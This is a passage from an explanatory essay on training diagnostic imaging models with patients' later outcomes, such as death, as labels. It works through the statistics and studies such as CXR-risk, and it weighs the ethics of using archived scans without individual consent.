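# Training diagnostic models on scans labelled with patients' later outcomes, and the ethics of using those scans without individual consent

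## The proposal and the terms needed to follow it

Outcome-based training builds medical prediction models from existing records. Researchers take scans from hospital archives, use death registers and later medical records to find out what happened to each patient, and train a model to predict that outcome from the scan. The patients came to hospital for care, not research, so the method raises the ethical question of whether researchers may use their scans without asking them.

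Suppose a 60-year-old man goes to hospital with a cough. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, looks at his chest X-ray, sees no pneumonia or tumour, and reports it as normal. Nine years later the man dies of heart disease. His X-ray is in the hospital's image archive and the date of his death is in a government register, but nobody links the two, and the radiologist never learns what happened to him.

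Lu, Ivanov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Learning to Assess Long-term Mortality From Chest Radiographs* that most chest X-rays are "normal" only in the sense that they rule out a particular diagnosis, such as pneumonia. The same image may still show some calcium in the wall of the aorta, or a heart slightly larger than it should be. Radiologists may read thousands of chest X-rays in a career, but those who rarely hear what happened to the patients a decade later have little chance to learn which of these small signs matter.

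The proposal is to link millions of patients' routine scans to records of what later happened to them, and to train a model on the pairs. Researchers call the joining of one person's entries in different databases record linkage. Routine scans are the X-rays, CT scans, MRI scans and mammograms that doctors order for ordinary care or screening. Each scan would carry an outcome label, which records what later happened to the patient ("died within ten years"). Most medical image models have instead learned from reader labels, which record what a doctor said the scan shows ("no pneumonia"). The simplest outcome label is all-cause mortality, or death from any cause.

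Hospitals are already building similar models. Penn Medicine's *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026) describes Percival, a model that University of Pennsylvania researchers trained on roughly 400,000 CT scans from about 50,000 patients. Percival detects signs of conditions unrelated to the reason for the scan, such as kidney disease and an irregular heartbeat, and its developers also want it to predict future disease. Doctors do not yet use it on patients, but the team hopes to begin testing it for regular clinical use early in 2027.

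### How a model learns from labelled images

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each dot. The model is a very long formula that turns those numbers into a single number between 0 and 1, which here represents the probability that the patient will die within ten years. The formula contains millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are unrelated to the patient's risk of death, so the output is useless.

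Training changes the weights in small steps. The software runs an image through the formula, gets a probability *p*, and calculates a penalty by comparing *p* with the label. The penalty is −ln(*p*) if the patient died and −ln(1 − *p*) if the patient lived. Suppose the model gives the man with the cough a 10% chance of dying within ten years. He did die, so the penalty is −ln(0.1), about 2.3. If the model had given him a 90% chance, the penalty would have been about 0.1. The software then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would shrink the penalty, adjusts each one slightly in that direction, and repeats the process with more images. After many thousands of images, the weights reflect whatever patterns of brightness are associated with early death. The method is attractive because it doesn't need to be given any information about hearts or calcium, but this also means it can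 be hard to say afterwards what patterns the model has learned.

A formula with millions of weights can memorise the images it is trained on. Researchers therefore fit the weights on one part of their data, the training set, and measure the model's accuracy on a separate part, the test set. Lu and colleagues had X-rays from 52,320 people in an American cancer-screening trial, and used none of the X-rays from 10,464 of those people, chosen at random, to develop the model.

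A random split of this kind does not show whether a model has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of disease. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a model can score well by recognising the machine, and it will score just as well on a test set from the same hospital. A harder test uses patients from another place or a later time. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) call this external validation in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Merlin, a model for reading abdominal CT scans, was trained on more than 15,000 scans taken at Stanford. Its makers then tested it on more than 50,000 unseen scans from four hospitals, according to *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026), an announcement by the US National Institutes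 of Health, which funded the work.

### Three numbers for judging a prediction

The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. NIH reports that when researchers used Merlin to predict which of two people was more likely to develop a given chronic disease within five years, it was correct 75% of the time, which is in effect an AUC of 0.75. Another model was correct 68% of the time.

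A hazard ratio is one group's death rate divided by another's over the follow-up period. Researchers usually express these rates per 1,000 person-years, where one person-year is one person followed for one year, because they do not follow everyone for equally long. Some people move away or drop out, and researchers can record only that they were alive until then, which statisticians call censoring. In the group that Lu and colleagues held back for testing, people in the model's top risk band died at a rate of 57.4 per 1,000 person-years, compared with 3.3 in the bottom band, and the hazard ratio was 18.3.

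The eighteenfold ratio compares the two ends of the scale, and fewer than one person in twenty fell into the top band. Much of the gap also comes from things a doctor knows without any model. When Lu and colleagues allowed for age, sex, smoking, past illness and the radiologists' own findings, the ratio fell to 4.8. The same predictions had an AUC of 0.75, which sounds much less dramatic than eighteenfold, so readers should see both the ratio and the AUC.

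Calibration is the agreement between the risks a model predicts and the observed rates. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 people a 20% risk of death, about 20 of them die. A model can rank people well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. In a test on 894 women, its AUC was high, at 0.91, yet the women had 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. They also point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then get a risk below 1%.

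None of these numbers is enough to justify using a model. Van Calster and colleagues say there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful. Usefulness depends on what doctors do with the prediction and how much harm each kind of mistake does. ADNEX informs a clear decision about whether to perform a more extensive operation. Surgeons who do so whenever the predicted risk reaches 10% accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer they treat properly. A predicted risk of death from any cause isn't tied to a particular decision, so someone has to specify which decision it should inform.

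### The terms of research ethics

Secondary use is the use of data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for, whether that was a patient's care or earlier research. Lu and colleagues used X-rays from people who had volunteered for screening trials and had given written consent to take part in them. The National Cancer Institute and an ethics board approved this secondary use. The man with the cough did not volunteer for any research, which makes his case harder, and most of the scans in hospital archives are like his.

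De-identified data are data from which someone has removed names and other identifiers. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes two methods a hospital can use. It can have a qualified expert determine that the risk of anyone identifying a patient is very small. Or it can remove 18 types of identifier, including names, medical record numbers and every part of a date except the year, provided that it knows of no way to identify the patient from what remains. Under the second method, the file can keep the year of the man's death but not the day or month. After de-identification by either method, the federal privacy rule places no further limits on what the hospital does with the data. Calling the data "anonymous" would still be too strong, because HHS describes the remaining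 risk as very small but "not zero". Before anyone removes the man's identifiers, someone has to use his name or another identifier to find him in the death register.

An ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board, is a committee that must approve research on people or their data before it starts. These boards and the consent rules they apply developed largely in response to researchers' abuse of the people they studied. The main American rules, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that federal agencies conduct or pay for. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a study as "minimal risk" if the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in a routine examination. This definition comes up often in arguments over medical records. The same text defines a human subject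 as a living individual, which fits poorly with research in which the label is often a patient's death.

Where the law allows it, an ethics board may grant a waiver of consent, which is permission to do the research without asking each patient. A waiver is different from an opt-out, under which researchers use a person's data unless that person objects. An opt-out gives people a say only if they hear about the project. Under an opt-in, researchers may use data only from people who actively agree.

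The choice between opt-in and opt-out consent can change who ends up in the data. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies that had sought permission to reuse health records and found an average agreement rate of 84% under opt-in. In the only study that used both methods, the rate was 21% under opt-in and 95.6% under opt-out. People who agree may also differ from those who do not, for example in income or education, and researchers call the resulting distortion consent bias.

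### The argument in five premises

Supporters of the proposal conclude that hospitals may link routine scans to patients' later outcomes, and let researchers train models on them, without each patient's consent. The full argument for this has five premises.

1. **Models trained on outcomes find risk that doctors miss.** The man's X-ray held some sign of what was coming, the radiologist did not report it, and a model could have caught it. Evidence that such predictions add nothing to what a doctor can already tell from the patient's age, habits, medical history and radiology report would refute this.

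2. **Acting on that risk helps patients.** Lu and colleagues suggest that a high score might prompt a doctor to check whether the patient is getting the recommended lung-cancer screening and heart-disease prevention. They also warn of needless tests, anxiety and refusals of insurance, and call for trials. The premise would fall if well-run trials gave doctors the predictions for some patients and not for others, and the first group fared no better.

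3. **Researchers cannot get usable data by asking each patient.** Many of the patients have moved or died, there may be millions of them, and those who reply may not resemble those who do not. A single project that asked everyone it could reach, and still gathered enough data from a broad enough range of people to train an equally good model, would be a counterexample.

4. **The risk to each patient is small.** This covers the chance that someone traces a scan back to a named person and also the damage that would follow. To refute it, a critic would have to show that outsiders can identify patients in such data at a realistic cost, and that those patients stand to suffer seriously for it.

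5. **Using the data without asking wrongs no one, or the good it does outweighs the wrong.** This is a moral claim, and it does not follow from the low risk of harm. Someone who reads a stranger's diary and puts it back unnoticed may have done no damage, and most people would still say that the reader wronged the diary's owner. Refuting the premise takes an argument that patients have a claim over their scans which this use violates, and that the benefit to other patients is not enough to override it.

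## Labels taken from what happened to the patient

Most medical image models learn from reader labels, partly because those labels are easy to get. According to slides from the National Academies, every hospital's image archive already holds X-rays with radiologists' interpretations, but X-rays paired with what happened to the patients are much harder to find.

A reader label depends on the image and on the training, attention and habits of the person who looked at it. The person who records an outcome, such as a registrar of deaths, has usually never seen the scan. If the radiologist missed something on the X-ray of the man with the cough, the reader label is wrong, but the mistake doesn't change the recorded date of his death.

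### What a model can learn from a reader

A model trained on reader labels gets the smallest penalty when its output equals the chance that a radiologist would report the finding on a similar image. If radiologists overlook one in five lung nodules (small round spots that are sometimes early cancers) at random, the model's best output for a nodule is about 0.8. A hospital that follows up every output above 0.5 would then catch all the nodules, including those that the radiologists missed. A model can therefore do better than the radiologists who labelled its training scans, provided that their errors are random.

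A model trained on radiologists' reports learns their consistent errors. If radiologists consistently overlook nodules behind the heart, nearly all the training images with such nodules are labelled "no nodule". The model learns to give these nodules a probability close to 0, and more data of the same kind will only make it more confident. A sign that nobody reports, such as a trace of calcium in the aorta, has no label, so training doesn't teach the model to detect it unless it accompanies something that radiologists do report.

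Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warned that health data measure both a model's inputs and its targets imperfectly, and that models can reproduce and even magnify the errors. These errors may affect some groups more than others. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that chest X-ray models were more likely to call a sick patient healthy if the patient belonged to an under-served group. Even a test like this can miss some errors if its labels come from radiologists' readings, because when the radiologist also missed the disease, the model's wrong answer is counted as correct.

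Reader labels are useful because they identify a finding, often with its location, and are available within hours or days of the scan. For a task that radiologists already do well, such as spotting a broken wrist, there is little reason to wait ten years for outcome labels.

### Why radiologists rarely learn what happened

After a radiologist reports on a scan, the patient may change doctors, move to another city and die years later at home. Many American health systems record a death only if it happens in their own hospital, and only about a third of American deaths happen in hospitals. A radiologist who looked up old patients would therefore find many of the dead still listed as alive.

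Even with better records, the effects would be too small for one person to notice. Suppose a faint sign on a chest X-ray raises the risk of dying within ten years from 12% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance, someone would have to follow about 2,000 patients with the sign and 2,000 without it for a decade. A computer with linked records can make this comparison, which no radiologist could do from memory. This is the main reason to expect that outcome labels could teach a model something doctors don't know.

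### Knee pain that the standard grade did not explain

The best-known test of this idea concerns pain from knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint breaks down. Black Americans report more of this pain than white Americans do. Radiologists grade the damage on an X-ray from 0 to 4 using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Earlier studies found that most of the racial gap in pain remained among patients with similar grades. The extra pain might have come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside the knee that the scale missed.

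Pierson, Cutler and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart in a 2021 paper in *Nature Medicine*, whose main results also appear in the National Academies slides. They reasoned that if a model could predict pain from the X-ray alone, and its predictions accounted for the gap, much of the pain must come from the knee. Their data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of volunteers aged 45 to 79 who had the disease or were at high risk of it. The 4,172 patients supplied 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. They filled in a questionnaire that gave each knee a pain score from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse pain.

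The pain score came from the same visit as the X-ray, so it is not strictly a later outcome. It is relevant here because, like an outcome label, it came from the patient and not from someone reading the image.

The team trained a neural network on 2,877 of the patients and kept the other 1,295 for testing. For each knee, the penalty was:

penalty = (actual pain − predicted pain)² + λ × Σ (actual feature − predicted feature)²

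The sum covers 19 features that radiologists had scored, including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, and λ sets their weight. These scores helped steer the training towards medically meaningful parts of the image. But the team chose λ and the other settings by how well the network predicted pain, and the trained network needed only the X-ray as input.

In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The researchers then fitted an equation that predicted pain from race and a measure of severity, to see how much of the gap remained after accounting for severity. With the radiologists' grade as the measure, 9.7 points remained, so the grade explained 9% of the gap. With the network's prediction, 6.1 points remained, so the prediction explained 43%. The prediction also explained more of the gaps by income (32%, against 16% for the grade) and by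 education (30% against 8%).

The network's prediction was still strongly related to pain after the researchers allowed for race, income and education, which suggests that it was not just identifying each patient's race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients. The researchers also retrained the network five times, each time leaving out one of the study's five recruitment sites and testing on it. On average, the prediction explained 31% of the racial gap in pain at the left-out site, compared with 7% for the grade.

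The racial mix of the training data also mattered. A network trained without scans from Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on mixed groups of the same size.

The network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, so it is a poor guide to how much any one person hurts. The researchers also could not say which features of the knee it used. This matters because researchers at Dartmouth Health and a veterans' hospital later trained models on the same collection of X-rays to "predict" whether people avoided beer or refried beans, and the models did surprisingly well by using shortcuts. The checks on race and recruitment site make a shortcut less likely in the pain study, but a test on patients from outside the Osteoarthritis Initiative would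 be more convincing.

Surgeons are more likely to replace a knee that has a high grade, so if the network was right, the choice of label affects who gets surgery. The team simulated a rule that required both severe pain and severe damage for surgery. When they measured damage by the network's score instead of the radiologists' grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify rose from 11% to 22%. The simulation did not test whether the operations would have helped.

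### Who gets a test for a heart attack

Outcomes can also expose mistakes in doctors' decisions. In *Health Data Platforms*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer summarise their study of how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack, which they define as a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. Chest pain may come from a blockage, acid reflux or a pinched nerve. To check for a blockage, doctors can thread a tube into these arteries, sometimes after a cheaper stress test. Both tests are costly, so doctors first have to guess who is likely to need one.

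The researchers trained a model on health records from a large teaching hospital to predict whether a test would find a blockage. The model used thousands of variables from these records instead of X-rays or CT scans, but its labels also came from what happened to the patients. The researchers then sorted the tested patients by predicted risk and calculated what the hospital had paid for each year of life that testing gained.

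The tests cost an average of $89,714 per year of life gained, which is reasonable by American standards. But the figure was $1,352,466 for the patients at lowest predicted risk and $46,017 for those at highest risk. If a year of life should cost no more than $150,000, doctors could have skipped 62% of the tests.

Under-testing is harder to show because untested patients have no test results. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the top tenth of predicted risk. They may have had good reasons for not testing the rest, such as something in a patient's manner or appearance that was not in the records. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at serious heart problems in the 30 days after the visit, an outcome that did not depend on the decision to test. Among the untested patients at highest risk, 15.6% had such a problem, a rate high enough to warrant testing under clinical guidelines.

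They also compared emergency shifts that test more patients with shifts that test fewer. Which shift a patient arrives on is largely a matter of luck, so the comparison resembles an experiment. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most had a death rate 2.5 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 32%. Better doctors on those shifts are unlikely to explain the difference, because they should have helped other patients too, and the researchers found no significant effect of more testing on health across all patients.

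This is good evidence that doctors were testing many of the wrong people, but it doesn't show that giving them a model would fix the problem. A different AI tool for suspected heart attacks, tried in 12 Australian hospitals, did not reduce cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks or unplanned cardiovascular readmissions within six months, according to the European Society of Cardiology (2024). Mullainathan and Obermeyer have a financial interest in opening up health data, since they co-founded Dandelion Health, which leases access to it.

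### Whether an outcome is the ground truth

Nightingale Open Science, a non-profit platform that Mullainathan and Obermeyer helped to build, links medical images to what they call "real patient outcomes". Every outcome reaches a model as an entry in a database, and somebody had to decide what to enter. An outcome therefore shouldn't automatically be treated as the "ground truth", machine-learning researchers' term for the correct answer that a model should learn. Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, raises this problem about heart attacks. A blocked artery is a physical fact, but a model has to predict a particular variable. That variable could be the blood level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, or a certain pattern on a heart tracing, and these can point to different conclusions about the same patient.

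The main patient outcomes for labelling scans differ in how accurately people record them, how long they take to appear, how closely they are tied to a disease, and how much they depend on access to care.

| Outcome | Accuracy of recording | Delay | Closeness to a disease | Dependence on access to care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | High in a national register, low in one hospital's own files | Usually years | Low | Low for recording the death, though care affects who dies |
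| Death from a named cause | Moderate, since a doctor has to judge the cause | Usually years | Fairly high | Moderate, since an undiagnosed disease may never reach the certificate |
| Later cancer diagnosis | High for cancers that doctors find, poor for those they do not | Months to years | High | High, since a diagnosis requires tests |
| Reported pain | Only the patient can say, and nobody can check | None, or as long as researchers choose | Varies, since pain has many causes | Low if researchers ask everyone, high if clinics ask only those who come |

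The recorded cause of death is often a guess, so labelling scans with death from a specific cause is not an obvious improvement on labelling them with death from any cause. Sudden cardiac death kills about 350,000 Americans a year, and in the vast majority of cases doctors cannot identify a cause even afterwards. When an old man with heart failure, diabetes and pneumonia dies, the date of death is clear, but there are several plausible causes. The doctor who fills in the certificate has to interpret the case, and can make consistent errors just as a radiologist reading a scan can.

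A later cancer diagnosis also depends on human judgement, since a pathologist usually confirms it by looking at tissue under a microscope. The larger problem is that people with no diagnosis all get the same label, even though some have a tumour that nobody has looked for. If poorer patients have fewer tests, a model trained on these labels will underestimate their risk of cancer. The heart-attack study avoided a similar problem by following untested patients to see who fell ill.

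Treatment distorts all four outcomes. Suppose a radiologist spots an early lung tumour, a surgeon removes it, and the patient lives another 20 years. The scan is labelled "alive at ten years". If surgeons cure most such tumours, the model will learn that they are not very dangerous, which is true only for patients who get the surgery. An outcome label records what happened under the care the patient received, and is not direct evidence of what would have happened without it.

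### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

The standard example of a badly chosen outcome comes from commercial software that American health systems use to select patients with complex needs for extra help. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, compared the risk scores from one widely used product with patients' actual health.

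Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The disparity came from the label the developers had trained the software to predict, which was the cost of a patient's care. They presumably chose it because sicker people tend to cost more and every insurer has the figures. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on white patients, and the software's accurate cost predictions underestimated how much care they needed. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

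An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught this, because by some measures cost was a good proxy for health. Kusner and Loftus explain the problem with using cost in a comment that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Treatment that people cannot get is, by definition, cheaper. Similarly, developers who label X-rays with later hospital admissions, prescriptions or operations are partly labelling them with who could get those things. They can check for this as Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues did, by comparing the predictions with a second, more direct measure of health.

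### Why death is the easiest outcome to check

Using death as the label avoids most of these problems. A patient either has or has not died by a given date, and two officials will not disagree about which. Governments register deaths for their own reasons, so the records include people who had not seen a doctor for years. Researchers can still link a death to the wrong person or miss someone who died abroad, but they can look for these clerical errors and count them. All-cause mortality is therefore the natural label for anyone who distrusts doctors' judgements as a source of truth.

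However, knowing only that a patient died gives very little information about disease. The faint sign discussed earlier raises the ten-year risk of death from 12% to 15%. If all the extra deaths are from heart disease, the risk of dying of heart disease doubles, from 3% to 6%, while the risk of dying of anything else stays at 9%. Researchers with an accurate cause of death would need about 750 patients in each group to detect the effect, instead of 2,000. With all-cause mortality, deaths from cancer, falls and car crashes obscure much of the effect, so the model needs far more scans to find it.

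Even a model that detects the signal cannot identify its cause, because the label records only that the patient died. The man with the cough died of heart disease, but his label would have been the same if he had died of lung cancer or in a house fire. A doctor could not have decided from a high predicted risk of death alone whether to prescribe him a statin, which lowers cholesterol, or order a CT scan of his lungs.

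## How a model learns to predict death from a scan

A training set labelled with deaths contains one image of the man with the cough and a label recording that he died within ten years. The model can learn about hearts only by comparing his image and label with those of thousands of other people, most of whom survived the ten years.

### One step of training

Most models that predict death from a scan are convolutional neural networks. The software slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the brightness values underneath and adds up the results. One filter might give high totals along edges, another in patches of even grey. The totals form new grids, the software slides more filters over those, and after many layers the numbers can represent something as large as the outline of a heart. The last layer combines these numbers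 into a single score *s*, which can be any number, and the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*s*) turns the score into a probability of death. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of −2.2 gives about 10%.

Developers usually start with a network already trained on another task, rather than with random weights, and continue training it on scans. This method is called transfer learning. Lu and colleagues used it with a network design called Inception-v4.

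The software next compares *p* with what happened to the patient. With the logarithmic penalty described earlier, the slope of the penalty as the score changes is *p* − *y*, where *y* is 1 if the patient died and 0 if not. The man died, so if the model gave him a 10% risk, the slope is −0.9 and the software changes the weights to raise his score. If he had lived, the slope would have been +0.1, and the software would have lowered his score, using weight changes a ninth as large. To change the score, the software works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight affected it, then adjusts each weight in proportion.

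This rule explains why the output ends up as a probability. Suppose 100 patients have X-rays that the network cannot tell apart, and ten of them die within ten years. When *p* is 0.1, the ten deaths push the score up by 10 × 0.9 = 9, and the 90 survivors push it down by 90 × 0.1 = 9, so the score doesn't change. The network cannot learn from these images which ten patients will die.

### Patients who drop out of view

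The calculation above needs a yes or a no for every patient. Suppose a woman has a chest X-ray, is alive at a check-up two years later, and then moves abroad. Nobody at the hospital knows whether she was alive five years after the X-ray, so her record is censored. Researchers who want a five-year label can leave her out or count her as a survivor, and either choice distorts the result.

Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% risk of dying in any given year, so 41% die within five years. After two years, half of the 810 still alive move away. The hospital records 190 deaths in the first two years and about 110 over the next three among the 405 who stay, or about 300 in all. Researchers would estimate a five-year risk of 30% if they counted the 405 who left as survivors, and 50% (300 of 595) if they excluded them.

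Survival training avoids both errors by treating each year separately. The model gives every patient a risk for each year, *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on, where *h*ₖ is the chance that someone alive at the start of year *k* dies during it. Statisticians call this the hazard. The patient's likelihood is the probability that the model gave to what the researchers observed:

- for a patient who died in year *k*: (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₖ₋₁) × *h*ₖ
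- for a patient lost after year *k*: (1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₖ)

The penalty is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, and the rest of the training is the same as before.

Suppose the model predicts a risk of 0.10 for every year. A patient who dies in year 3 survived two years and then died, so the likelihood is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The woman who moved abroad survived two years and her outcome after that is unknown, so her likelihood is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Years 3 to 5 don't appear in her formula, so they don't affect the weights. If researchers wrongly counted her as a five-year survivor, her likelihood would be 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The software could then reduce her penalty by lowering the predicted risk for three years in which researchers had no data on her.

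The method also gives the right answer for the 1,000 patients. In year 1, 100 of 1,000 die. In year 2, 90 of 900 die, and in year 3 about 40 of the 405 who remain. The rate is 10% each year, which compounds to the true 41% over five years. This works only if the people who leave have the same risk as those who stay. If patients move in with their children because their health is failing, those who stay are healthier than average and the model will underestimate the risk of death. A national death register helps, since it also covers people who have moved within the country.

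Stanford researchers applied survival training to 3D scans in *Time-to-Event Pretraining for 3D* (2024), partly because leaving out censored patients biases a model. Plain classification is still common. Peltekian, Senkow and colleagues used it in *Imaging-Based Mortality Prediction in Patients with Systemic Sclerosis* (2025) on 2,125 chest CT scans of people with the disease, which scars the skin and organs. The scans date from 2001 to 2023, so the most recent patients cannot have had five years of follow-up. The five-year results still include all 2,125 scans, so recent patients were counted as survivors unless they had already died.

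The best of the team's three networks had an AUC of 0.769 for death within one year, 0.801 within three and 0.709 within five. Peltekian and colleagues attributed the drop at five years to the difficulty of predicting further ahead, but wrong labels may also have contributed. They did not compare the networks with a prediction from age and sex alone, so their study can't show how much the scans added to those two facts.

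Another common method, the Cox model, gives each patient one score instead of a risk for every year. For each death, the formula compares that patient's score with the scores of everyone the researchers were still following on that date. The woman who moved abroad would count in these comparisons for two years and then drop out. The hazard ratios in medical papers usually come from Cox models. The C-index extends the AUC to censored data. It is the share of pairs, among those where researchers know which patient died first, in which that patient had the higher predicted risk. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, as it is for the AUC.

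### CXR-risk and the two screening trials

Lu and colleagues trained their model, CXR-risk, as a classifier, giving it the X-rays and the label but not how long each participant had been followed. They suggest that training it as a survival model might make it more accurate. Leaving out follow-up time does less harm in their case because half the participants were followed for more than 12 years and three quarters for at least 10.5.

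The X-rays came from the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian (PLCO) Cancer Screening Trial, which enrolled symptom-free people aged 55 to 74 at ten American sites between 1993 and 2001. To develop the model, the team used 85,748 X-rays from 41,856 people. They fitted the model's weights on X-rays from four fifths of the people and chose its settings using X-rays from the rest.

One test group was the 10,464 PLCO participants held out of training. The other was 5,493 people from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), all current or recent heavy smokers, followed for about six years. Information about deaths in both trials came from yearly questionnaires, relatives and the National Death Index, a register covering the whole United States.

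CXR-risk gives a probability of death, which the team divided into five bands using cut-offs from the development group. The three lowest bands each covered a quarter of that group, the "high" band covered the next 20%, and the "very high" band covered the top 5%. Each hazard ratio below compares a band with the lowest one. The adjusted ratios account for ten risk factors, including age, sex, smoking and diabetes, and for nine types of finding that radiologists had reported.

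| Risk band | PLCO: deaths / people | Hazard ratio | Adjusted | NLST: deaths / people | Hazard ratio | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 97 / 2,543 (3.8%) | 1 | 1 | 20 / 752 (2.7%) | 1 | 1 |
| Low | 216 / 2,769 (7.8%) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 64 / 1,679 (3.8%) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Moderate | 339 / 2,674 (12.7%) | 3.3 | 1.7 | 115 / 1,723 (6.7%) | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| High | 500 / 2,006 (24.9%) | 7.0 | 2.6 | 114 / 1,159 (9.8%) | 3.9 | 2.3 |
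| Very high | 250 / 472 (53.0%) | 18.3 | 4.8 | 61 / 180 (33.9%) | 15.2 | 7.0 |

In PLCO, 53% of the people in the top band died during the follow-up, a striking result for one X-ray of a person without symptoms. But only 250 of the 1,402 people who died in the test group, or 18%, were in that band, so a hospital that acted on it alone would miss the other 82%. Including the "high" band would cover just over half of the deaths, but the hospital would have to contact 2,478 people, almost a quarter of the group, and about 70% of them had no recorded death. The other 652 deaths were among the 7,986 people whom the model rated as moderate risk or lower, a group large enough to have many deaths even though each person's risk was fairly low.

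### How much the X-ray adds to a questionnaire

In the top PLCO band, the adjustment cut the hazard ratio from 18.3 to 4.8. Hazard ratios multiply, so they are best compared on a log scale, where a little over half of the association remained. In NLST about 70% remained, perhaps because everyone in that trial had smoked heavily, so smoking explained less of the difference between those who died and those who survived. The adjusted NLST hazard ratio is also less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 to 12.1.

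The adjustment for smoking was rough. It grouped people as current smokers, former smokers or people who had never smoked, so a man who quit after two years of smoking was in the same group as one who quit after 40. If the network detects lung damage from four decades of cigarettes, the adjusted ratio includes that as new information from the X-ray, although a doctor could have got it by asking how much the man smoked.

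The model looks less impressive when measured by AUC. In PLCO, ten self-reported risk factors had an AUC of 0.76, slightly better than the 0.75 CXR-risk achieved from the X-ray alone. Combining them raised the AUC to 0.78. In 100 pairs of people, each with one who died and one who did not, the risk factors would assign the higher risk to the person who died in about 76 pairs, and adding CXR-risk would raise that to about 78. In NLST, the risk factors and CXR-risk each had an AUC of 0.68, and the combination had an AUC of 0.72.

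The radiologists' findings predicted survival much less well, with AUCs of 0.58 in PLCO and 0.59 in NLST. Adding CXR-risk raised these to 0.74 and 0.70. The gains were larger mainly because the findings alone are a poor guide to who will die, since the radiologists were looking for disease and weren't trying to predict survival. A fairer test is to add CXR-risk to the risk factors and findings combined, which raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.78 in PLCO and from 0.70 to 0.73 in NLST.

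Lu and colleagues call the model's gain over risk factors modest and compare it with the gain from the coronary calcium score, a CT measure of calcium in the heart's arteries whose use treatment guidelines support. In another study, that score raised the AUC for predicting heart attacks and similar events from 0.79 to 0.83. So the results support the first premise, that outcome-trained models find risk that doctors miss, but the gain is small.

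One reason for the small margin is that an X-ray shows a person's age and sex. The team made heat maps of the areas that most affected each score. Many highlighted the heart and the aortic knob, the bulge where the body's main artery arches over. Others highlighted the outline of the breasts, the waist and the chest wall, which could indicate sex and body build. In one man who later died of cardiovascular illness, the map highlighted the middle of the chest and the aortic knob. His X-ray also showed wires from earlier chest surgery, which his doctors presumably knew about. The maps don't show which features within the highlighted areas affected the score.

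Higher scores were also associated with death from several causes. After adjustment, people in the top PLCO band had 11 times the rate of death from lung cancer of people in the bottom band, 3.6 times the rate from cardiovascular disease and 27.5 times the rate from respiratory disease. The cardiovascular figure in NLST was 47.8, but its confidence interval was so wide (6.1 to 374.9) that we can conclude little more than that the rate was higher. The team suspects that CXR-risk measures general health rather than detecting cancer.

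The model did fairly well on technical points. For 573 people who had a second X-ray because the first was badly exposed or cut off part of the lung, the two scores were closely correlated (0.89). The model slightly underestimated risk in PLCO. Its calibration couldn't be tested properly in NLST because it predicted 12-year risk and the trial had only six years of data on deaths.

It is less clear whether the results apply to ordinary hospital patients. The participants were volunteers without symptoms who stood upright for a standard X-ray, and most were white (87% in PLCO and 93% in NLST). Even the man with the cough falls outside the population the team tested the model on, because he had a symptom.

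### An earlier attempt with 48 CT scans

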